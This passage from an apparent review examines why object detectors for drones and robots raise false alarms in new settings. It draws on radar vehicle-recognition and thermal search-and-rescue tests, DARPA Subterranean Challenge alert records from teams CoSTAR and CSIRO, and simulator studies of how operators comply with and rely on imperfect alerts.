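A detector can also do badly in a new place because it learned to rely on the background in its training images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground. Shaya trained networks to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart using images of vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Some networks received the whole image, some only the square around the vehicle, and some only the background with that square blacked out.

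| What the network received | Correct on familiar scenes | Correct on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On familiar scenes, a network could identify the vehicle three times out of four from the background alone, compared with 2.5% for random guessing, because particular vehicles had stood on particular patches of ground. On new scenes, the background lowered the network's accuracy, and removing it raised accuracy by eight percentage points. Twenty years earlier, researchers had found that vehicles in MSTAR, the standard set of radar images of military vehicles, could also be identified from their backgrounds. With a modern network, Shaya could still identify the MSTAR vehicles 73% of the time from a thin frame of ground at the edge of each image.

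Pretraining on more radar data did not fix this. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a large network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8% on the new scenes, compared with 22.8% for a network pretrained on photographs. The official benchmark ranks the two types of network in the opposite order, so SARATR-X isn't necessarily worse, but both did poorly on the new scenes. On familiar scenes with the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X was four to six percentage points more accurate than the other network, which suggests that it relied more on the background.

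Every image in this test contained a vehicle, so the networks could mislabel vehicles but couldn't raise a false alarm on empty ground. Venkat and Anjali measured both detections and false alarms with a small detector that looks for people in thermal images taken from drones. When pictures from the same recordings appeared in both the training and the test data, the detector found 32.7% of the people and raised 0.11 false alarms per picture. When the test recordings were new, it found 12.3% and raised 0.18 false alarms per picture. The comparison is exploratory, because they had tuned the detector's first filtering step on pictures from some of the recordings later used as new test data. They also had to infer from file numbers which pictures belonged to the same recording.

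Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (search and rescue), used a detector to analyse 18,759 images from about three weeks of drone flights in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, who went missing in Japan. On HERIDAL, a standard set of aerial photographs from mountain rescue exercises, the detector had found 84% of the people with a precision of 79%. On the search images it produced no useful lead, which may be because she was not in any of them. But it also missed members of the search team who were in view, and it labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

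The photographs in the HERIDAL benchmark were taken from high above open terrain with the camera pointing down, but the trees in this part of Japan were so dense that drone teams often flew below the treetops with the camera at an angle. Altitude and resolution also varied widely across the flights, so a person could appear at many different sizes. The result shows that a good benchmark score can badly mislead a search team, but not which of these differences caused the poor performance.

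False alarms were also common in tests on a more recent dataset of images from a police search over forest. In results summarised by Venkat and Anjali, software that flags anything unusual had a precision below 3.5%, so at least 96 of every 100 alerts were false. A network trained to recognise people failed on the same images.

### New sensors and viewing angles

Changing the sensor or its angle can be as disruptive as changing the location. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others, with the total number of training images held constant. Networks trained at a single angle got 83–89% of the vehicles right at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at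 the angle closest to the test angle.

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, examined public datasets for training software to spot small drones. Many thermal cameras adjust contrast automatically from one frame to the next, some sharpen the image, and some print timestamps or crosshairs on it. A network may learn to rely on these features, which can change when a team changes cameras.

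Lenhard and colleagues then trained several networks of different sizes and generations. The choice of training data affected performance more than the choice of network, so buying a newer model may not help much if its training images are unsuitable. Even the best combination of network and training data missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were especially common when the drone was very small, when it flew in front of buildings, and when its temperature was close to the background's, which makes it nearly invisible to a thermal camera.

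SeeByte's commercial *ATR System* recognises objects in sonar images. Its information page states that the software works only on the sonar it was tuned for, at the same range and altitude. This is probably accurate, since vendors have little reason to exaggerate such a restriction. A navy that changes its sonar would have to retune the software before relying on its earlier false-alarm rate.

### Objects missing from the training data

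No training set covers everything a robot will encounter. Developers can teach a detector to reject some common confusers, as Lenhard and colleagues did with birds and aircraft, but this helps only with the confusers the developers anticipated. SeeByte's software needs separate tuning even for 15-centimetre and 30-centimetre cylinders, and good tuning can take two to three thousand views of a target.

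A further problem is that software that identifies vehicles usually has to pick a label from a fixed list. Shaya tested how a network performs when its reference images cover some vehicles better than others. With no images of any vehicle within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network recognised 22.4% of the vehicles. Shaya then added images at the test angle for all but a few vehicles. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network mislabelled most of them as vehicles it had images of from that angle.

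Adding good reference images for some vehicles therefore made the network worse at recognising others. The training data at least included those other vehicles from different angles. A network with a fixed list of labels has no correct label for a vehicle it never trained on, so unless the software can also label a vehicle "unknown", it could show the operator an ordinary van labelled as the truck the operator is looking for.

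### Glare, dust, darkness and distance

Bad weather and poor light can make a detector fail even in a familiar place. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added simulated glare, smoke, dust, rain, blur and darkness to photographs from two search-and-rescue datasets. They chose each detector's threshold on clear photographs and kept it fixed, as a rescue team would probably have to do during a mission.

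Of the conditions tested, only glare from water added many false alarms. On 862 photographs of actors posing as lost or injured people, one detector's false alarms rose from 33 to 655 with glare, while its recall fell from 88% to 63% and its precision from 97% to 51%. Someone who checked only recall would see that the detector missed more people, but not that the operator had twenty times as many false alarms to reject.

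The other conditions mostly caused the detectors to miss people. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv11, another of the detectors, found under the harshest version of several conditions. SARD is the dataset of actors photographed from fairly low altitude, and HERIDAL is the mountain-rescue dataset.

| Condition | People found, SARD | People found, HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 89% | 77% |
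| Glare | 67% | 65% |
| Smoke | 39% | 41% |
| Dust | 6% | 10% |
| Rain | 86% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 48% | 0.3% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Rain and blur seem to impair detection far more on HERIDAL than on SARD, but probably because of how Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated them. They scaled the blur to the size of the photograph, which made it 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, although most people are about the same size in pixels in both datasets. A team therefore can't use the rain and blur results to judge whether flying lower would help.

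All three detectors found nobody in the darkest images, which simulate dim dusk rather than complete darkness. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because average precision, which takes every possible threshold into account, also fell to 0.01 or less. YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night-time drone photographs. Those photographs show city streets, so part of the failure may come from the change of scene, and there was no matching daytime test to separate that effect from the effect of darkness. An operator would get no warning of this kind of failure, because a dark picture full of undetected people produces the same result as an empty one.

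Venkat and Anjali filmed a person walking along a trail and checked how often the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring candidates. From 117 metres up, the walker was among them about 2% of the time when the software shrank each picture to its usual input size, and 92% of the time when it cut the full-resolution picture into 24 tiles and examined each one. Tiling took 24 times as much computing, and at 9 metres it did much worse than shrinking (4% against 69%). A drone that changes altitude may therefore need to change how it processes its pictures. The footage came from a single site, and even a successful detection came with at least 15 false candidates.

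### Concealment and decoys

At the same site, Venkat and Anjali tested the effect of clothing. They filmed a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes, lying in the open in one clip and sitting by a tree or half hidden under branches in others. From 60 metres or higher, the person was among the top 16 candidates in at most 7.5% of the pictures, whichever detector they used. When the person put on a bright vest, the best detector included them in the top 16 in up to 100% of the pictures at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, but only 33% at 117 metres.

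Each arrangement had only 5 to 83 pictures, and pose, height and cover changed together, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The effect of the vest is still large enough to matter to a search planner. A team could lower the threshold to catch people in dull clothing, but detecting a person who ranks below the top 16 candidates in a picture would also produce at least 16 false alarms from that picture.

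A different sensor can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Venkat and Anjali describe a 2021 system by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber that combines thermal images from many points along a flight path, which blurs out the leaves and branches above a warm body. In 17 field experiments along planned routes, it found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest and raised one false alert. The drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of only one metre per second, and the people had to keep still and be warmer than their surroundings. Eight of the flights covered about six hectares in total, so the system is better suited to checking a small area thoroughly than to searching a mountainside.

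An armed opponent may also use decoys to cause more false alarms. Both Ratches and DARPA list decoys among the main obstacles, but neither gives figures. In principle, decoys are harder to deal with than natural clutter because they are designed to score as highly as real targets. Raising the threshold would then remove real targets about as fast as decoys. The operator may also be unable to tell them apart if the sensor doesn't record the features that distinguish them.

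### Thresholds and confidence in the field

All of these changes make it hard to know what a confidence score means. Even on the clear photographs of actors, the same rule for balancing misses and false alarms gave very different thresholds for the three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested: 0.30 for YOLOv11, 0.60 for the second and 0.96 for the third. A score of 0.9 would raise an alert from the first two but not from the third, so an operator can't read any of these scores as the chance that someone is there.

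Developers can calibrate a detector by adjusting its scores to match real probabilities on a test set, but the match no longer holds if targets are rarer in the field. Suppose half the views in a test set contain a target, but only one in 4,000 does in the field. A score of 90% that was correct in the test would then mean about a 0.2% chance that a view in the field contains a target.

A threshold chosen for its false-alarm rate avoids this problem, since that rate depends only on views without targets. But it can still give more false alarms than intended when those views change. Venkat and Anjali measured this effect on mountain photographs from HERIDAL. They trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, and an even smaller one of their own. They used one location to choose thresholds that gave each detector at most 0.5 or 1.0 false alarms per picture, then applied those thresholds unchanged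 at 15 other locations.

| Detector | False alarms per picture, target 0.5 | False alarms per picture, target 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Venkat and Anjali's own | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| YOLO11n, first run | 1.70 | 3.08 |
| YOLO11n, second run | 0.87 | 1.68 |

Every threshold let through more false alarms than intended. The excess also differed between the two runs of YOLO11n, which used the same training recipe on different machines and software versions. A team therefore can't set the threshold by assuming that false alarms in the field will be a fixed multiple of those in the test, such as twice as many.

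The best-known military example of misplaced confidence is harder to interpret. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental targeting program to the news site Defense One, which published his account as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data, Simpson said, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

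The 25% in Simpson's account came from a test with a different sensor, and the 90% was the program's own confidence, not a measured success rate. Some retellings mistakenly present the program as 90% accurate in testing and 25% accurate in use. Military Times, for example, describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions". The published account does not give the number of images, the number of false alarms or the criteria for a correct answer. The story fits Shaya's finding that a change of viewing angle can sharply reduce accuracy, but it can't show how large the effect usually is.

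### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers usually report average precision. To calculate it, they plot precision against recall as they lower the threshold, then measure the area under the curve. With several classes of object, they average the results. A score near 1 means the detector can find nearly all the targets in the test images with few false alarms among its alerts.

Most test images contain targets, but a search drone mostly photographs empty ground. The 862 photographs of actors contain 1,097 people, and on the clear versions one detector had a precision of 97%, with 33 false alarms, or about one for every 26 photographs. At that rate, an hour-long search flight that took 1,800 pictures would give the operator about 69 false alarms. If one missing person was visible in one of those pictures, precision would be about 1%. The benchmark doesn't measure performance on empty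 ground, so its score doesn't indicate whether real terrain would be easier or harder than the test photographs.

Average precision also does not account for the choice of threshold. A detector can have high average precision in every location because it ranks targets well above clutter, yet give higher scores overall in one location than in another. The rescue team has to set one threshold before take-off, and a threshold that works in one location can produce more false alarms where scores are higher. Comparing average precision would not reveal the excess false alarms that Venkat and Anjali found.

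In the version of the HERIDAL benchmark that Venkat and Anjali downloaded, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Removing the copies changed their results by less than one percentage point because they were already testing on locations separate from those used in training. Another team using the published split, however, could have overestimated a detector's performance because it had memorized the images. Splitting photographs taken seconds apart on the same flight between the training and test sets causes a milder form of this problem.

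Even a test on new locations with a fixed threshold doesn't directly measure an operator's workload. Venkat and Anjali's best arrangement, in which a larger network on the ground rechecks the drone's candidate detections, raised 0.64 false alarms per picture. At two pictures a second, that is about 77 a minute. Many of these may be repeated detections of the same object in successive pictures, and Venkat and Anjali have not yet measured how many separate alerts would remain if the repeats were grouped.

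## Records from robot teams supervised by one person

CoSTAR and CSIRO Data61 competed in the September 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA's underground search competition. Both teams recorded how many detections their robots made, how many of these went to the supervisor and how many were real. They also recorded how many alerts remained after software grouped repeated detections of the same object. Unlike tests of a detector alone, these counts come from missions in which the person checking the alerts was also running the robots.

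### The task and the scoring rules

The competition imitated searches of collapsed mines, caves and city tunnels after an earthquake. DARPA hid mannequins, backpacks, ropes, phones and other objects in a course with dark, dusty and smoky stretches. A team scored a point for each object whose type it named correctly and whose position it gave to within five metres. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) specified two 30-minute preliminary runs with 20 objects each and a 60-minute prize run with 40. Teams knew the types of object in advance but not their locations.

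Each team had one supervisor, who could not hand over to anyone else during a run. Up to four colleagues stood nearby to repair robots and change batteries. They could talk to the supervisor, but the rules barred them from seeing maps or pictures from the course, so they could not help check alerts.

To discourage guessing, DARPA accepted only 25 scoring reports in a preliminary run and 45 in the prize run. A wrong report lost no points, but it counted toward the limit, as did a second report of the same object. A team that found all 40 objects in the prize run could therefore make only five mistakes. According to *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023), the two best teams each scored 23, so either could have sent 22 wrong reports without losing a point. Supervisors could not know this during the run, so the limit probably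 made them warier of doubtful alerts than a rescue coordinator would want.

### Team CoSTAR's filter

In an earlier round, the Urban Circuit of February 2020, CoSTAR's operator failed to pick out some real objects in time because they were mixed in with hundreds of false alarms. Lei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Early Recall, Late Precision*, describe the seven-stage filter that the team used in the 2021 final. The early stages were meant to flag every real object, even if they also raised many false alarms, and the later ones to remove as many of the false alarms as possible. The first four stages ran on the robots, the next two on a computer at the entrance to the course, and the operator was the seventh.

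1. Each robot carried five cameras that together covered almost every direction. Software picked out the least blurred frames, and a neural network searched at least five a second from each camera for the known types of object. Each type had its own threshold, which the team chose to give the best F-score on the training data. The F-score is a single number that combines precision and recall.

2. The software then checked the colour inside each bounding box. It multiplied the network's confidence by a colour score between 0 and 1 and applied the same threshold again. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a box with a confidence of 0.8 and a colour score of 0.3 would fail, because the product is only 0.24. The colour score was deliberately generous, and a box could get full marks even if only part of it was the right colour.

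3. The robot grouped repeated detections. If it had barely moved or turned since it last detected an object of the same type, it ignored the new detection. Otherwise it worked out the object's position from the direction of the camera and the distance measured by a laser scanner. It then either matched the detection to an object already on its map or added a new one. The distance also gave a rough size for the object, so a "backpack" two metres wide would get a low size score.

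4. The robot reported an object to the base station only after several detections, and it favoured objects with high confidence. Each report contained at most four pictures, chosen for brightness, sharpness, closeness and confidence. This kept the reports from overloading the radio network.

5. The base station merged reports of the same type of object if their positions were close together, whether they came from one robot or several.

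6. It then ranked the merged groups. Each detection's score was its confidence multiplied by its colour and size scores. A group's score was the average over its detections, with a penalty if there were only a few.

7. The operator looked at the groups, highest scores first, and decided which to send to DARPA. The operator could also correct an object's position before sending it.

The colour and size checks worked because the team knew exactly what it was looking for. A rescue team searching for someone in unknown clothing could not use the colour check, and a person lying half under rubble has no fixed size in a picture. Merging by distance is easier to reuse, but it assumes that real objects are far apart. Lei and colleagues warn that it can combine objects on different floors of a building.

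### From 9,000 detections to 60 alerts

Lei and colleagues counted what remained at three points in the filter during the second preliminary run, using data from three robots. They estimate that an operator needs 5 to 10 seconds to review an alert and accept or reject it, and they used the midpoint, 7.5 seconds, to calculate checking times. The earlier worked examples also use this figure, which is the team's estimate rather than an average of timed checks.

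| Point in the filter | Items to check | Time to check them all | Different real objects | Different false objects | Precision by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector and colour check | 9,064 | 18.9 hours | 9 | 278 | 3.1% |
| Reports sent by the robots | 283 | 35 minutes | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| Groups shown to the operator | 60 | 7.5 minutes | 9 | 48 | 15.8% |

Without the later stages, half an hour of searching would have produced almost 19 hours of checking. Even the 283 robot reports would have taken longer to check than the run lasted. Checking the final 60 groups required about a quarter of the run time, or 5 to 10 minutes if the estimate of 5 to 10 seconds per group is right.

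The last precision figure in the table is 15.8% (9 real objects out of 57, the other 48 being false), whereas the published figure is 17.24%. The published figure equals 10 out of 58, which suggests that it counts groups for the real objects (10, because one object appeared twice) but distinct objects for the false ones (48). The error is small, and the corrected figure is consistent with the paper's claim that precision rose fivefold.

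The detector made thousands of false detections because the cameras took so many pictures. If all 15 cameras supplied five frames a second throughout the run, the network processed about 135,000 pictures, and its 4,490 false detections amount to one for every 30 pictures. That rate is not unusually high, since one detector had about the same rate on clear photographs of actors posing as lost people.

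About half of the 9,064 detections were correct, so precision was 50% when counted by picture but only 3% when counted by object. The robots had flagged each of the nine real objects about 500 times on average, and each false object about 16 times. Reporting only the first figure would be very misleading about how many different objects the operator had to rule out. The difference also helps explain why requiring several detections before sending a report was useful. Many false objects probably resembled a target only briefly or from one angle, while a real backpack was recognizable in many pictures.

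Most of the time saved came from grouping repeated reports. The number of items fell by a factor of 32 between the first two rows of the table, but the number of different false objects fell only from 278 to 99. The further drop to 48 is slightly odd, because the two stages at the base station merge and rank reports without discarding any. Several false objects of the same type probably lay close together and ended up in one group. This saves the operator time, but a real object could also be lost in a group of false ones.

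In the prize run, three robots produced 7,655 detections, which the filter reduced to 305 reports and then to 52 groups. Checking every detection would have taken 16 hours, compared with 38 minutes for the reports and 6.5 minutes for the groups. Only four of the 52 groups were real, so precision was 7.7%, about half that of the preliminary run. Precision fell because the robots had trouble exploring the course and came across only four objects that their cameras could detect. The filter let through about as many false groups as before, 48 compared with 50. The operator probably had more than 52 groups to check, because the team also used other robots whose data it could not recover.

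### Objects lost along the way

All nine real objects in the preliminary run and all four in the prize run reached the operator, which is encouraging, but 13 objects are too few to show that the filter is safe. A filter that wrongly discarded one real object in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The annotators worked from the software's detections and reports. If they counted only objects that appeared there, the count would omit anything the detector never flagged, and the detector's recall would be 100% by definition.

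The operator sent no false objects to DARPA in either run but rejected a real one in the preliminary run, a backpack that the robot had photographed from far away in a dark area. Lei and colleagues suggest that the operator may not have tried as hard as possible in a practice round. That may be true, but the picture would have been just as hard to judge in the prize run. The limit on scoring reports also gave the operator a reason to reject doubtful pictures.

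The ranking seems to have worked well. Lei and colleagues write that the nine real objects were among the first the operator saw, but do not give the objects' exact positions in the list. If real objects reliably appear near the top, an operator who runs out of time will miss few of them by ignoring the rest of the list.

These records don't show how much of CoSTAR's improvement since 2020 came from the filter, because the team had also changed its hardware and algorithms, and the course was different. In a fair test, operators would run the same mission with and without the later stages, which nobody could arrange during a competition.

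### Team CSIRO Data61's alerts

CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score in the prize run and took second place on a tie-break. It used two tracked robots, two walking robots and two drones, although not all of them in every run. The team trained a different neural network from CoSTAR's, using more than 30,000 pictures from 12 locations, including 9,000 with no object in them.

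The next table compares the alerts from CSIRO's ground robots with CoSTAR's final groups. The checking times for both teams use CoSTAR's estimate of 7.5 seconds, so CSIRO's are only rough.

| Team and run | Alerts | Real | False | Share real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSTAR, second preliminary (30 min) | 60 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 7.5 min |
| CoSTAR, prize run (60 min) | 52 | 4 | 48 | 8% | 6.5 min |
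| CSIRO, first preliminary (30 min) | 188 | 13 | 175 | 7% | 23.5 min |
| CSIRO, second preliminary (30 min) | 106 | 11 | 95 | 10% | 13 min |
| CSIRO, prize run (60 min) | 203 | 29 | 174 | 14% | 25 min |

In two teams that used different networks and filters, between 7% and 17% of alerts were real. Operators on both teams therefore spent most of their checking time on false alarms, even after the software had grouped repeated alerts.

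In CSIRO's first run, the robots produced an alert about every ten seconds. Checking them all would have taken more than three-quarters of the run. About a quarter of the false alarms showed parts of the robot itself, because someone had incorrectly set up the mask that marks which part of the picture the software should ignore. The team corrected this before the second run. The mistake accounts for roughly 44 alerts, or about half of the difference in alerts between the first two runs. A rehearsal on a real robot would catch this kind of false alarm, but a test on stored photographs might not.

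In the first run, the software detected one real object but did not report it because its score was below the reporting threshold. Three other objects that the robots detected did not count either, because in each case the data did not reach the base station or the interface did not show the object clearly enough before time ran out.

### Merging detections from several robots

CSIRO's software also shared detections between robots to avoid repeats. In the 2020 Urban Circuit, each robot kept its own list of objects and removed an object after 30 seconds without detecting it, or once the robot had moved more than 30 metres away. The team chose these short limits because each robot's estimate of its own position drifted, so a robot that kept objects listed for longer might have matched a new object to an old one. But a robot returning to a place it had already searched flagged the same objects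 again.

By the final, all the robots placed their detections on a shared map that corrected for drift, so they could keep a record of objects indefinitely and recognise those that another robot had already reported. This saved the operator 17 alerts in the first run, 5 in the second and 27 in the prize run. Without it, the operator would have had between 5% and 13% more alerts to check. At 7.5 seconds an alert, the saving in the prize run comes to a little over three minutes.

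This benefit is small compared with what CoSTAR gained by grouping each robot's own repeats, because robots that divide up a course efficiently rarely see the same object. The shared map probably prevented more alerts than these counts show, since they leave out repeats that a single robot avoided when it returned to an earlier spot.

The first picture of an object was sometimes too dark or too small for the operator to judge, and the software then suppressed later, better ones as duplicates. For the final, the team changed the software to add a new picture to the existing alert whenever the robot had moved at least a metre closer to the object. The operator could then look through all the pictures of an object in one alert.

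CSIRO tried to prevent false alarms by collecting training images in as many places as it could, but the competition courses still differed from all of them. Kottege and colleagues concluded that tracking objects over time was the only effective way to reduce false detections. That conclusion covers only the methods they tried, and the system they describe had no equivalent of CoSTAR's colour check.

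### What high workload cost

CSIRO's records of the prize run account for all 40 hidden objects. Robots could recognise the visual objects in a picture, and they detected the others, phones and gas sources, by their signals.

| Outcome | Visual objects | Phones and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Detected and scored | 20 | 3 |
| Detected but not scored | 1 | 4 |
| Passed but not detected | 3 | 0 |
| Never passed | 9 | 0 |

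The robots detected 21 of the 24 visual objects they passed, but the team lost more points on nine others that the robots never got near. Differences in exploration also explain how CSIRO beat CoSTAR in the prize run despite having about four times as many alerts to check. CoSTAR scored 13 points and came fifth, mainly because its robots struggled to explore the course.

The four phones and gas sources are the clearest sign that the supervisor had too much to do. The software marked each place where a robot had picked up a signal and showed how strong it was, but the supervisor had to infer the position of the source. Kottege and colleagues write that three of these objects were hard to locate because of the supervisor's high load near the end of the run. Their results table lists four, the number needed to account for all 40 objects, and instead attributes the difficulty to signals that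 were too sparse or unspecific. Both explanations may be correct, since a supervisor with more time could have sent a robot back to collect more readings.

False alarms were only part of that load. By the end of the run, all but one of the ground robots were stuck or had fallen over. The supervisor was steering the last one through a cave by hand and dropping radio relays so that it could collect data from the fallen robots. The final object report arrived with 25 seconds left, and one more object would have won the competition. The 174 false alarms would have taken about 22 minutes of the hour to check, so they probably contributed, but the records don't show whether fewer of them would have given the supervisor time to locate the phones.

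Alerts also arrive unevenly when robots lose radio contact. CSIRO's robots stored detections while out of range and passed them on when they met another robot or came back within range of the base. A supervisor might therefore receive nothing from a robot for 20 minutes and then get all its alerts at once. The prize run averaged 3.4 alerts a minute, but some periods may have been much busier.

Supervisors still had to check detections when robots drove more autonomously. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, describe Team MARBLE, which came third. Its robots worked on their own for the whole hour of the prize run, apart from five interventions by the supervisor. The software combined repeated detections into a single estimate of each object's position, but the supervisor made the final decision on what to report.

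All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms in the same tunnels. There seem to be no comparable public counts from later robot competitions, including DARPA's Triage Challenge (2024–2026), in which robots look for casualties and assess their injuries. In tests on mountain photographs, newer detectors still raised more false alarms than intended in unfamiliar places, so the problem may remain.

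### Supervised and unsupervised robots in 16 missions

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, a CSIRO and Monash University study of 16 missions, shows how long alerts go unreviewed when the operator has other work. It first reviews four one-hour runs in natural caves. The robots were most active in the first half of each run, which left the operator enough time to review the list of detections and reject most of the false alarms. The operators took direct control of a robot less than 4% of the time. They found 16 objects, two of them by looking at the map rather than from an alert.

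The other 12 missions were a controlled experiment at an outdoor test site in Brisbane. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs behind them, supervised three or four robots in half-hour searches for 16 objects. In half of the missions, the operator could steer the robots or tell them where to go, and in the other half, the robots chose their own routes. The operator still checked the detections when the robots chose their own routes, because the false-alarm rate was too high to let them submit their own finds. The experiment therefore tests the effect of steering only when the operator is also checking alerts.

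| | Operator could steer | Robots chose their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Average time from detection to the operator's first look | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from first look to scoring report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Operators who could steer the robots found more objects but were slower to deal with the robots' detections. The average time from detecting an object to scoring it was about 3 minutes 20 seconds when the operator could steer and about half that when the robots chose their own routes. Operators also rated the missions with steering as significantly more demanding.

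The difference in objects found depends heavily on one pair of missions, in which the team with an operator in control found 14 objects and the unsteered robots found 7, because an added obstacle had left a gap that they had trouble getting through. The total of 81 is also slightly too high. The tables for the individual missions add up to 79 without the two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 and 72. Steering seems to help most when a robot gets stuck and to make little difference otherwise.

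The delays are harder to interpret because each operator did the mission with steering first and then repeated the same course without it, so familiar objects may have been quicker to recognise the second time. In the missions without steering, operators also weren't allowed to correct an object's type or position, which removed a step between looking at an alert and reporting it. Nobody had told them to report as fast as possible in either condition. The extra workload probably accounts for some of the difference, but the experiment can't show how much.

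The records show that the time needed to check an alert is a poor guide to how long it will wait. Forty-three seconds into the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin that represented a survivor. The operator first looked at the picture more than ten minutes later, after looking at seven other objects that the robots had detected in the meantime, and reported the survivor almost three minutes after that.

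## Experiments on how operators respond to false alerts

In a simulator, psychologists can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same, which nobody could do in the robot competitions. In a typical experiment, volunteers do two or three tasks at once, and software alerts them to events in one of the tasks. The researchers script the software's errors in advance, so that one group gets frequent false alarms and another gets frequent misses. Some experiments add a group with perfect alerts and a group with none. Much of this work was done in the 2000s at the University of Illinois and the US Army Research Laboratory.

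### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency not to act while there is no alert. The operator of a search drone complies by looking at a picture the software has flagged, and relies on the software by not searching the unflagged pictures.

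Meyer proposed in 2001 that the two kinds of error affect these responses differently. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn that alerts are often wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, because people learn that the system sometimes gives no alert when there is a problem. They then have to keep watching for problems themselves, which leaves less attention for other tasks.

If people respond rationally, false alarms should not affect reliance. When the false alarms come from a low threshold, the absence of an alert is more trustworthy than it would be at a higher threshold, because the software flags anything remotely suspicious.

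### Simulated drone flights

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) tested the prediction in two experiments. Participants flew a simulated drone along a series of routes, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. A sound alerted them when the software flagged a possible failure. According to a later summary in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance. The measurements of the other tasks were too imprecise to settle the matter.

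Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, repeated part of this work with an eye tracker. Each of 39 student pilots flew a drone to a series of targets and answered questions about them, such as what weapons stood on one side of a building. On the way, they looked for small camouflaged targets and watched for ten system failures. Some failures occurred during quiet parts of the flight and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

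The false-alarm-prone alerts included three false alarms and one miss, while the miss-prone alerts included one false alarm and three misses. Pilots knew only whether their alerts were perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
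| Time to first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of quiet flying spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged targets found in quiet flying | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The eye movements largely fit Meyer's prediction. Pilots with miss-prone alerts looked at the gauges as soon as an alert sounded, but they also watched the gauges more when no alert was sounding. The extra watching did not help them detect more failures. Pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts took 16 seconds to look, then about 7 more to respond, presumably because they were checking whether the alert was true. Pilots with perfect alerts responded almost as soon as they looked.

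Pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts spent nearly as much time watching the gauges as pilots with no alerts, although the software missed only one failure. This result does not fit the others. The false alarms may have made these pilots suspicious of the software in general.

The evidence is limited because each pilot experienced only four errors. The difference in camouflaged targets found was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The reported times may also be unreliable, because the unaided pilots' average first look came later than their average response, which is impossible if both averages cover the same failures.

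### A test with many more errors

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a simpler experiment to get a clearer answer, and published the journal version in 2007. They gave 32 students two tasks of equal priority: keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick, and checking an awkward gauge, pressing a key if its value left a permitted range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 test trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

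The false-alarm-prone software raised an alarm in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without a failure. The miss-prone software raised an alarm in only 8 of the 40 trials with a failure and never raised a false alarm.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Discriminability (d′) for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
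| Average response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The report's text reverses the first two joystick errors, but this is probably a mistake, because it also describes the perfect alarm as the better condition.

The key measurement is joystick error, which researchers recorded before any alarm or failure. At that point, a participant who fully relied on the software would have ignored the gauge. Participants with false alarms steered much worse than those with perfect alarms, even in trials where the alarm never sounded. False alarms therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance. Misses did not reduce both, since participants responded to the miss-prone alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm.

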